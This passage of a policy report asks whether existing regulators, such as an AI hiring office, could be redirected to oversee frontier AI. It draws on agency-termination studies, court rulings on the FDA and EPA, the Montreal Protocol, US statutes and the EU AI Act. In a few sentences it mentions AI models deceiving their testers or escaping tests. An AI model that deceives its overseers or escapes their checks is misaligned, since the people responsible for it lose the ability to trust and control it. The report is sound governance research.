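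Judgements of an agency also depend on when they are made. In 2004 Roberts explained how FEMA had kept its focus on natural disasters, but after Katrina he explained how it had gone wrong. A history of the CDC that stopped in 1949 would have described an agency spending most of its money on a disease that no longer existed. The British planners looked excellent in 2019. Any verdict on an AI office that has not yet faced a serious incident deserves suspicion for the same reason.

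With five changes and at least four possible causes, a reader can also make almost any theory fit. Witt had discretion, similar tasks, a recent disaster and the president's friendship, and any of these might explain his success. A fairer test would choose the agencies before looking at the results. The 22 bodies that became part of Homeland Security would make a good set, because they all acquired the same new priority at about the same time but differed widely in how close their old work was to it. Researchers could compare how much of each body's older work survived, and whether the bodies whose old work was closest to the new priority did better at it. Cuéllar's figures cover one of the 22, the Coast Guard.

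## Statistical studies of agencies, staff and preparedness

Larger samples avoid some of the problems with famous cases. Political scientists have used official directories to trace hundreds of American agencies, including many little-known ones. Economists have done similar work with personnel records, and public health researchers have compared countries. These studies measured outcomes close to redirection, such as whether an agency survived or how far its contracts ran over budget, rather than redirection itself.

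### How often governments close agencies

In 1995 Republicans in Congress targeted three science agencies in the US Interior Department. They abolished the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its functions. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its people and work moved to the third target, the US Geological Survey, which survived. A count of closures would include both abolished agencies, although only the closure of the Bureau of Mines destroyed much capacity.

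For years the best-known figures on agency survival came from Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman listed the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 and again in 1973. Of the 175 on the first list, 148 were still there 50 years later. The two lists together contained 421 agencies, of which 27 no longer existed by 1973.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found far more closures. It used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory bodies and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 had closed. That is 59 per cent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis's article gives 62. On average, almost 4 of every 100 existing agencies closed each year, more than ten times the rate among Kaufman's 175 agencies.

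The difference arises mainly because Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two dates, which misses short-lived agencies that opened and closed in between, such as one that lasted from 1933 to 1946. Kaufman also left out bodies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure. Finally, agencies founded before 1933 were more likely to be created by statute, and Lewis found that this makes an agency about half as likely to be closed in a given year as one created by executive action.

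A president can set up a frontier AI body quickly by executive order, but a later president can end it just as quickly. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher when the sitting president came from a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. In wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to mobilise, the risk was about two and a half times as high as in peacetime. An existing office with a statute behind it therefore has an advantage over a new one that the invented comparison of delays left out.

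These findings also slightly weaken the theories of McCubbins and Moe. Legislators who design an agency to resist their successors assume it will survive, but Lewis doubts that structure protects a policy much if the next majority can close the agency. He suggests that detailed statutes and procedures may work better.

The main difficulty in applying Lewis's figure to redirection is his definition of closure. He counts an agency as closed if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff stayed on. A hiring office that became the Frontier Model Authority and moved to another department would count as closed. FEMA kept its name through Witt's reforms, so Lewis would not count them as a closure. The 59 per cent must therefore include some agencies that governments successfully redirected and leave out others, and nobody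 can tell from the total how many.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed studies of agency survival and found that they had tested different hypotheses with different definitions and methods. They recommend studying transitions, or what agencies turned into. For this report's question, that would be far more useful than another count of terminated agencies.

An agency's survival is also a poor sign of its quality. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, the bodies that carry out much of the government's routine work, between 1989 and 2012. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. This is a reason not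 to assume that a purpose-built AI body would be better than a redirected one, though the British replacements mostly took over existing work and did not face a new danger.

### When an agency is most at risk

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, asked how the risk of closure changes as an agency ages. The economist Anthony Downs had argued that this risk falls steadily from the start, because an agency gains supporters with time. Theories of deliberate design suggest the opposite, since the coalition that built the agency is strongest when the agency is created and later breaks up.

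Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises and then falls. Politicians learn about an agency mostly from rare events such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Closing it costs money and is hard to undo, so they wait for more evidence. The risk should rise as bad news about weak agencies comes in, then fall because the surviving agencies have mostly avoided serious trouble.

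They tested this on a cleaned version of Lewis's data that excluded temporary agencies. Of the 398 agencies, 227 (57 per cent) had closed. The risk of closure peaked at about five years and then declined, with a smaller bump at 28 years that may only reflect how few agencies lasted that long. Other versions of their model put the peak between five and twelve years. They also found fewer closures when the government ran large deficits, which fits their view that closing an agency costs money in the short run, even if politicians say it saves money.

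A five-year-old hiring office would be near the age when agencies are most at risk. A new frontier body would reach that age soon after it became useful. If it needed three years to begin adequate oversight, as in the hypothetical comparison, it would have only two years of results to show by year five.

The learning explanation is plausible, but the data do not prove it. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party, which could produce a similar curve, but they couldn't rule out that agencies become more expensive after a few years. They also didn't test whether closures followed visible failures, which would have been the most direct check.

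### Changing the mission before or after the law changes

*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) is the study closest to the question of redirecting. It covers 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which had ceased to exist by the end. Boin and colleagues compared the statements of purpose that agencies supplied for the government manual each year and counted every purpose added or removed. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times.

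Many writers on management think organisations must adapt to survive. A rival school, organisational ecology, holds that change is dangerous because it uses up resources and makes an organisation look unreliable. After adjustment for size, legal origin and similar factors, agencies that changed their mission were neither more nor less likely to survive, which gave little support to either theory overall.

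But timing seemed to matter a great deal. An agency that changed its mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting it was about seven times as likely to be closed in a given year as one that did not. An agency that changed its mission two years before the law was about four times as likely to be closed. Agencies that changed their mission two years after the law had about an eighth of the usual risk. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for clear orders.

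In this sample, agencies that moved first often did not last. This is a problem for anyone hoping that the head of the hiring office will reinterpret its statute and start work on frontier models without asking, though theories of gradual change treat this kind of reinterpretation as a normal way for institutions to develop.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, partly because each kind of early or late change appears in only about 50 or 60 of the study's 4,885 agency-years (one agency observed for one year). The measure of early change also includes only cases in which Congress then intervened. It misses agencies that quietly widened their missions and that Congress left alone, which is what a successful conversion would often look like. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since an agency that expects trouble has a reason to look for a new purpose.

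Boin and colleagues also point out that a mission statement may hide what an agency really does. For decades, the Forest Service's legal duties included wildlife, but it went on counting timber. If an office took up frontier models early, trained good staff and then merged into a larger AI regulator, the study would count the office as terminated, but people worried about catastrophic risk would probably be pleased.

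### Regulators with several purposes

Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) compares American regulators that only regulate with those that also do other work, such as collecting revenue or providing services. It uses scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire the White House budget office used to grade federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Regulators with several purposes scored worse on average, as one would expect from the theory of divided effort.

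The scores are one administration's judgement of how well its programmes were run, and legislators may give extra purposes to agencies whose work was already difficult. Carrigan also studied the Minerals Management Service, which collected royalties from offshore oil and regulated the safety of drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, many people blamed the combination of these two tasks, and the government split up the agency. Carrigan thinks the combination explains less of the failure than critics supposed, and that separating related tasks makes them harder to coordinate.

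The hiring office would not fit neatly into this comparison, because both of its tasks would be regulatory. Carrigan's result is a reason to expect the office to perform somewhat worse if it took on frontier models as well, but it gives no good estimate of how much worse. The result is also about agencies that hold several purposes at once, whereas much of the loss in performance from redirecting an agency might come in the first few years, while staff are learning.

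### Staff who disagree with the new priorities

The best evidence on reluctant staff comes from procurement officers, who manage the government's contracts with suppliers. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration records to identify which civil servants belonged to the president's party. They then looked at procurement officers because cost overruns and delays on a contract are fairly easy to measure.

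Democratic and Republican officers might handle different contracts, so Spenkuch and his co-authors compared the same officer before and after the presidency changed hands. When the president came from the other party, the officer's contracts had more delays and cost overruns about 8 per cent larger. The researchers think the most likely reason is morale, meaning that people put less effort into a mission when they disagree with the leadership.

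The 8 per cent increase is relative, so if contracts normally ran 10 per cent over budget, they would now run only 10.8 per cent over. On this evidence, officials who dislike their new leaders mostly keep doing their jobs. This is mildly encouraging for redirecting an office whose staff care more about discrimination than about catastrophe.

But the comparison understates the difficulty of redirecting in one important way. A procurement officer does the same job under every president, while an auditor of hiring software who starts testing models for deception has to learn a new job as well as accept new priorities, and the 8 per cent includes nothing for that. Procurement also has contracts and deadlines that show when someone is slacking, so effort could fall much further on work that nobody can easily check. On the other hand, party is only a rough guide to what staff think of a new task,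 since a Democrat and a Republican in the hiring office might both be glad to work on dangerous models, or both resent it.

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied the career records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a term and in agencies whose general outlook differed from the new president's. They also found signs that some managers one level down stayed in the hope of being promoted into the resulting vacancies.

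Spenkuch and his co-authors found no such political cycle in the civil service as a whole. Both results can be true, because the senior officials whom Bolton and his co-authors studied are a small group with the most influence to lose. This suggests that if an AI office were redirected, most of its staff would stay but some experienced senior officials would leave. The office would lose some of the judgement and contacts that made it worth reusing, but it could fill the vacant posts with people who understood frontier models, if it could afford them. Neither study shows which effect would be larger, because both examine changes of president, not changes in an agency's purpose.

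### Whether general preparedness helps

Covid-19 let researchers test whether general preparedness helps against a threat that nobody had planned for in detail. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain, which had a plan for influenza, came second.

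Both then suffered badly. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared wealthy countries' scores with their outcomes in the first months of the pandemic and found that the index did not predict the results. Other early studies found that better-prepared countries reported more deaths.

However, countries with good laboratories and honest statistics also record more of their Covid-19 deaths, and rich countries tend to have older populations, who were much more likely to die of the disease. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems. To correct for under-reporting, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, they calculated how many deaths each country would have had if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country. They then divided the excess deaths by this number, so a country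 with 20,000 excess deaths and 10,000 predicted from its age structure would get a ratio of 2.

After these corrections and an adjustment for national income, countries with higher scores had lower ratios. Preparedness seems to have looked ineffective in the early studies at least partly because of how they measured deaths. But the new result depended on one research institute's estimates of excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths, they did not find the same relationship. Some of the co-authors had also helped to create the index.

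If the corrected result holds, it modestly supports building capacity that isn't tied to one threat, as Winter and Bullock recommend for AI. It supports converting a narrow office more weakly, because the index scores a whole country's laboratories, hospitals and emergency plans, most of which exist to deal with disease of some kind. Auditing an AI hiring tool also has much less in common with testing a model for deception than preparing for one respiratory virus has with preparing for another.

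### What surveys measure about AI governance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. One of the risks was "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI and so can't manage its risks. Of the 272 experts, 155 claimed expertise on this risk.

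The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures. The averages for governance failure and for competition between developers were between 14 and 17 per cent. Competition had the higher average, so the one for governance failure was probably close to 14. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the average for governance failure fell to between 5 and 10 per cent.

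The survey's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a much lower bar than mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Inadequate rules cause harm mainly by failing to stop other dangers, so the estimate for them overlaps with those for weapons, cyberattacks and other risks. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The survey also deliberately left "pragmatic" efforts vague, so some experts may have pictured new agencies and others a wider role for existing ones. It had no question about which measures would work.

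The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November and written mainly by people at Chinese institutions, uses public documents to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI as of 31 August. It checks 130 facts, such as whether a country had an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and uses them to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. It does not combine the tiers into a national score or a ranking.

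Countries did best at setting standards and watching for signs of risk. In each of these areas, 16 of the 24 reached one of the top two tiers, described as having relatively stable arrangements. Only six did so for reporting incidents and near misses, and only five for controls on how companies deploy AI. The weakness in incident reporting is striking because reporting channels are probably among the easiest parts of regulation to adapt from other fields.

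The assessment can't show how much capacity a country could redirect, partly because it counts a rule, duty or reporting channel only if it specifically covers AI. It gives no credit for general laws on cybersecurity and data protection, so a country with a skilled cybersecurity agency that could start handling AI incidents next month might look unprepared. The assessment does count decisions about particular AI products by data protection, consumer and competition authorities. Those decisions show some cases in which older regulators have already acted on AI, but not what else those regulators could do.

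Other parts of the assessment are based on the assumption that capacity will transfer. To reach the top tier for laws and policies, a country needs rules on AI-generated content as well as binding duties for general-purpose or generative models. Labelling fake videos is useful, but officials who enforce such labels may be no closer to overseeing a model that deceives its testers. The health index had the same problem until a pandemic provided some results to compare it with, and there are no comparable results for AI governance.

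No published survey seems to have asked directly whether existing AI regulators could take on catastrophic risk, how long that would take or what work they would drop. Officials whose agencies have already received new AI duties are best placed to answer, but only 12 of the Delphi experts said they worked for a government. Their agencies' records could also provide better evidence than opinions. The Coast Guard's records of hours spent on each mission showed how far its older work fell after 2001, and an AI regulator could start keeping the same kind of records before its duties change.

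## Court rulings and treaty changes that turned old powers to new risks

The FBI moved hundreds of agents to counterterrorism without needing a judge's approval. Legal powers are harder to redirect than staff, because anyone burdened by a new rule can sue, and a court may decide that the legislature never gave the agency that power. The rule then fails even if the danger is real and the agency's staff are competent. The best-known American cases concern tobacco and greenhouse gases.

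### Cigarettes as drug delivery devices

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules to stop children from smoking. The rules banned sales to anyone under 18, free samples, and outdoor advertising near schools and playgrounds. The FDA relied on a 1938 statute under which a product that isn't food can count as a drug if its maker means it to change how the body works. The agency reasoned that nicotine was a drug because it caused addiction and changed people's moods, as manufacturers intended, and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it.

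Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rules by five votes to four. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, Justice O'Connor (2000) asked what would follow if nicotine fitted the definition, without deciding whether it did. The statute allows drugs and devices on the market only if they are safe for their intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so it would have had to ban cigarettes. But Congress had passed several tobacco laws that left cigarettes on sale and barred agencies from requiring their own health warnings. O'Connor also doubted that Congress would hand over such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion".

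The old law's wording nearly covered cigarettes, but its remedy didn't suit them. Similarly, if a law lets an office order employers to stop using biased software, that remedy doesn't suit a model that is dangerous before any employer has it.

The FDA's past statements also hurt its case. The agency and its predecessor had told Congress since 1914 that they had no power over ordinary tobacco products. O'Connor accepted that an agency may change its mind, but Congress had written its tobacco laws on the understanding that the FDA lacked this power. If an AI regulator tells legislators today that frontier models are outside its remit, they may pass laws based on that answer, which could weaken any later claim to authority over those models.

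The O'Connor Institute notes that Congress superseded the ruling in 2009 with a statute that gave the FDA power over tobacco. The statute replaced the safety test, which no cigarette could pass, with a test of whether a measure was appropriate for protecting public health. It also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes altogether. Congress told the agency to reissue most of its 1996 rules, so the earlier work was used after a 13-year delay. The statute also let the FDA extend the law to other tobacco products by regulation, and in 2016 the agency did so to cover e-cigarettes.

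### Greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set standards for new cars if it judges that a pollutant from them contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. Campaigners asked the EPA to set such standards for greenhouse gases. In 2003 the agency refused, citing the tobacco ruling, and Massachusetts and other states challenged the refusal in court.

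The states won in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), again by five votes to four. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) explain in *Eliminating the Foundation* why the tobacco ruling did not help the agency. The Clean Air Act's definition of an air pollutant was broad and clear. Regulating emissions would not lead to a ban on cars, because the EPA would have to consider cost and available technology. The agency also couldn't point to any action by Congress that conflicted with such regulation. The majority accepted that legislators might not have foreseen global warming, but thought Congress had chosen broad words so that new science would not make the Act obsolete.

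In this case, outsiders used a court to redirect an unwilling agency. After a change of president, the EPA concluded in December 2009 that six greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" obliged it to regulate, and the first standards for cars followed in 2010.

The EPA then tried to extend its rules to factories and power stations, which need permits under other parts of the Act if they emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Far more sites emit that much carbon dioxide than emit that much sulphur dioxide, so applying these limits literally would have raised the number needing an operating permit from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The EPA therefore set a much higher threshold for greenhouse gases. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot rewrite a number in a statute, and that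 a site's greenhouse gases alone could not make it need a permit. But if a site already needed one because of ordinary pollutants, the EPA could make it limit greenhouse gases too. The ruling therefore still let the EPA regulate sites that produced 83 per cent of the greenhouse gases from fixed sources, compared with 86 per cent under its own plan.

The EPA did worse in court with its Clean Power Plan of 2015. A rarely used section of the Clean Air Act required the agency to base emission limits for existing power stations on the "best system of emission reduction". Earlier rules under that section had relied on cleaner equipment or practices at each plant. The new limits were so tight that companies would have had to generate less electricity from coal and more from gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) six of the nine justices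 held that the EPA had no power to reshape the industry in this way.

The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which grew out of the tobacco case and others like it. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly authorised it, and a plausible reading of the statute is not enough. No fixed sum makes a question "major". In this case the majority pointed to the obscurity of the section, similar schemes that Congress had rejected, and the EPA's lack of expertise in running the electricity grid. Justice Elena Kagan objected that Congress uses broad words because it can't foresee every problem, which is close to what the Court had said in 2007.

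*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller questions too. For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Now a judge must decide which reading is best. Congress can still give an agency discretion openly, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". But courts give more weight to a reading that the agency adopted soon after the law passed and has kept ever since. An agency that has just found a new use for an old law does not get that extra weight. In the terms of Mahoney and Thelen's table, American officials now have less discretion over what a vague rule covers, so conversion is less likely than it was when the table was published.

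### When the agency gives the power back

In February 2026 the EPA, under President Trump, revoked the endangerment finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026) argues that the section of the Clean Air Act behind these standards covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It adds that climate policy is a major question that Congress never clearly authorized the agency to decide. It also calls the standards futile, because ending all emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of measurement error.

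Kranz and her co-authors reply that the Supreme Court rejected much of this reasoning in 2007 and that Congress has since passed laws that build on the EPA's authority. But all five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, while three of the dissenters remain.

The repeal of the EPA's climate rules shows that legislative gridlock gives an agency's new policy only limited protection. Congress did nothing, but a new president had the agency read the statute differently. The EPA dropped an attack on climate science from its proposal and based the repeal mainly on the argument that it lacked legal power. If courts agree that the best reading of the statute excludes climate change, later presidents will need a new law to restore the standards.

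Environmental and health groups sued within a week, as Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* recounts, and 24 states followed in March. On 5 October a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database. In September the EPA (2026) had also repealed most of its limits on greenhouse gases from power stations and proposed ending the rest.

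Unlike the Coast Guard's new mission, which took hours from its old ones, the standards had also helped with the Act's older purpose, since burning less fuel produces less soot and smog. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the completed and proposed repeals, together with a possible weakening of ordinary exhaust limits, would cause 95,000 premature deaths from dirtier air between 2032 and 2050.

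### How agencies adapt when Congress doesn't act

In *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014), Jody Freeman and David Spence studied what agencies do when Congress is too polarised to update their laws. They compared the EPA's work on climate with the work of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity. They found that both agencies moved cautiously, considering what courts, Congress and the White House would accept. They concluded that agencies are better placed than courts to bring old statutes up to date, partly because agencies answer to elected politicians and know the subject.

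The energy commission has had the better record. A 1935 law requires it to keep electricity rates "just and reasonable". For decades it did this by checking each utility's costs, but in the 1990s it began to rely on competition and ordered utilities to open their power lines to rivals. The Supreme Court upheld the main parts of that policy in 2002. The commission was applying a broad standard to an industry it had regulated for 60 years, whereas the Clean Power Plan moved the EPA into the commission's field.

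The EPA's caution could count against it in court. When the agency raised the permit threshold to spare small businesses, the Court treated the need for that change as evidence that the agency had misread the statute. Freeman and Spence wrote before *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*, so their case for letting agencies take the lead now better describes what they would like courts to do than what courts do.

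### An ozone treaty that came to cover climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the protocol. India, China and others objected that an ozone treaty was the wrong place to regulate gases that do not deplete it. In October 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over about three decades.

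Several features of the protocol made this possible. Members could change its scope by an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it, so nobody had to argue that HFCs had been covered all along. HFCs came from the same industry as the older chemicals, and countries could track them through the same licences and reports. The protocol had also helped to create the problem by driving companies to HFCs. Its fund could again help developing countries pay to switch, and those countries got later deadlines. Some large chemical companies supported the change because they had substitutes to sell. By then most countries had nearly finished phasing out the worst ozone-destroying chemicals, so adding HFCs took little away from that work.

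The protocol also has a quicker procedure, called adjustment, for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. An adjustment binds every member without a new round of ratification. Members could not use it for HFCs, because the protocol did not yet cover them. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over some of the Act's thresholds.

The EPA meanwhile tried to restrict HFCs by reinterpreting an old law. The ozone section of the Clean Air Act lets the agency control what companies use to replace ozone-destroying chemicals. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that a company already using HFCs had completed that replacement, so the EPA couldn't use this power to make it switch again. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency explicit power over HFCs, with support from both parties and from manufacturers. Both attempts involved the same goal, chemicals and agency,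 but only the explicit change in law survived. Changing the rules openly was slow, however, and seven years passed between the first proposal and the Kigali Amendment.

### Existing American powers over frontier AI

Until Congress acts, American officials who want to oversee frontier models have to use statutes written for other purposes. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends this as the most effective near-term approach in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a report for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether such statutes could support a full system for licensing frontier models and tracking the chips used to train them. Their short answer is no, but they found many partial tools. They rate how likely the government is to use each power and deliberately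 don't predict who would win in court, though the tobacco and climate rulings allow some guesses about that.

Controls on exporting advanced chips look the most secure. The Commerce Department regularly changes its list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export. After Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall just outside limits set in 2022, the department issued a rule in October 2023 that covered the new versions and took effect within days. Extending the controls to a new product is an ordinary use of the department's power. However, the controls mainly slow foreign developers and do nothing about a model that escapes a test inside an American company.

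Export controls on the models themselves are less secure. The regulations generally exempt anything already published, so they don't cover most open models. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules blocked speech in advance. Bullock and colleagues think the case for restricting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may be stronger because people can't read weights the way they read source code. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to its list of controlled exports, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, and no court ruled on it.

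Powers to collect information also look fairly secure. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defence. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defence to cover more kinds of emergency. The Biden administration based its reporting rule for frontier developers on this section. The government had mostly used the section for one-off industry surveys, so a permanent duty to report was unusual. Still, asking a handful of companies for reports is far less intrusive than reshaping an industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also demand confidential business information for industry studies without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

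Other parts of the Defense Production Act depend on consent, so fewer people have a reason to sue. One lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use it to agree on safety standards or a pause without fear of prosecution as a cartel. Another lets agencies hire people outside the usual civil service rules and pay them more, which would ease the shortage of technical staff. But Congress must keep renewing the Act, and the version that Bullock and colleagues describe ran only until September 2025.

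The government can also attach safety conditions to its contracts. It already requires suppliers of refrigerators and air conditioners to report on ozone-depleting chemicals. Bullock and colleagues call the legal test for such conditions lenient, though several appeals courts blocked President Biden's order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A company can avoid the conditions by turning down government contracts.

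The FTC's power to punish "unfair or deceptive" business practices is harder to judge. The agency extended it once before, to sue companies that protected customers' data poorly. Most settled and accepted outside audits, and some had to delete models built on illegally collected data. The FTC could bring similar cases against developers who sell unsafe models. Individual cases are less likely than a general rule to trigger the major questions doctrine. But the law concerns harm to consumers, and commentators quoted in the report call it an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

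The boldest proposal, which relies on the Defense Production Act, looks the least legally secure. The act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, so in theory the government could direct chips only to developers that met its safety requirements. No president has used this power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used a related power to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from making something. A licensing system built on such an old and neglected clause would closely resemble the Clean Power Plan.

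Judges only sometimes give presidents more room on national security. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, and the Biden administration used it to propose that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. That use is close to the Act's text. In February 2026, however, the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Act would be an even weaker basis for rules on an American company's own training runs.

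The remaining proposals mostly fail for more particular reasons.

| Existing law | Possible use on frontier AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Permits for models that could work out secret nuclear weapon designs | May restrict speech, and officials may struggle to show that a developer had reason to expect harm |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Lawsuits to stop the release of a model that helps make weapons | The developer may not be "knowingly" helping anyone |
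| Controls on dangerous pathogens | Oversight of models used in biology | Existing rules cover transfers of pathogens, and health officials read their power narrowly |
| Communications Act of 1934 | Closing data centres in an emergency | The clause concerns radio stations and devices suitable as navigation aids, and no president has used it on AI |

Losing in court also takes much longer than the 12 months the invented comparison allowed for a failed attempt to redirect the hiring office. The FDA lost in court 43 months after issuing its tobacco rules. If a failed attempt takes that long, and the legislature starts on a new body only afterwards, redirecting needs a chance of success above 64 per cent to be faster on average, up from one third.

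## The European AI Act: a law about uses extended to frontier models

Congress hasn't written a law on frontier models, so American officials look for powers over them in old statutes. In the European Union, by contrast, legislators were already negotiating a law about uses of AI when ChatGPT appeared, and they added rules for general-purpose models to the same bill. The AI Act therefore covers both hiring software and frontier models, and one office in Brussels works on both.

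### A product-safety law with a list of uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on EU laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, a manufacturer must check that a product meets the requirements before selling it, usually by following technical standards, and attach the CE mark. An independent body checks some of the riskier products. National inspectors monitor the market and can order companies to withdraw unsafe goods.

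To fit AI into this system, the European Commission sorted uses into four levels of risk, which its *AI Act* page still sets out. The law bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who can borrow money, and companies must meet detailed requirements before selling such software. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other uses carry no new duties. As an example of why Europe needs the law, the Commission says it is often hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant.

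The design worked badly for general-purpose models. The maker of a lift knows what it will be used for, but the developer of a language model may not, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that built a tool for ranking applicants would have had most of the duties, and the developer of the underlying model might have had none.

### How models got into the bill

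Governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. National ministers agreed a negotiating position in December 2022 that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and voted for separate duties on the developers of large models. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties in November and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead. In December negotiators settled on basic duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

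In a copy of the negotiated draft hosted by Algolia, the article that defines a model with systemic risk is numbered 52a because the negotiators inserted it after an existing Article 52. This was layering, in Mahoney and Thelen's terms, although it happened before the Act became law.

Systemic risk is a broad category. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists chemical, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and risks to fundamental rights. A campaigner against discrimination and a biosecurity researcher could both support that list, which is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas hoped for. The list also leaves officials to decide how much time to spend on each danger.

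### Who enforces each part

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties began in stages. Its rules for uses of AI and its rules for AI models now differ in almost every practical way.

| | Rules for uses | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | The purpose of an AI system | The abilities of a model, whatever people use it for |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
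| Strongest remedy | Taking a system off the market | Taking a model off the market |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned uses, and €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| When duties begin | February 2025 for the first bans, but December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk uses | August 2025, though the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026 |

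The AI Office also supervises some uses. Under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, it is responsible for an AI system if the company that built it also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes several exceptions, including AI for policing, border control and the courts.

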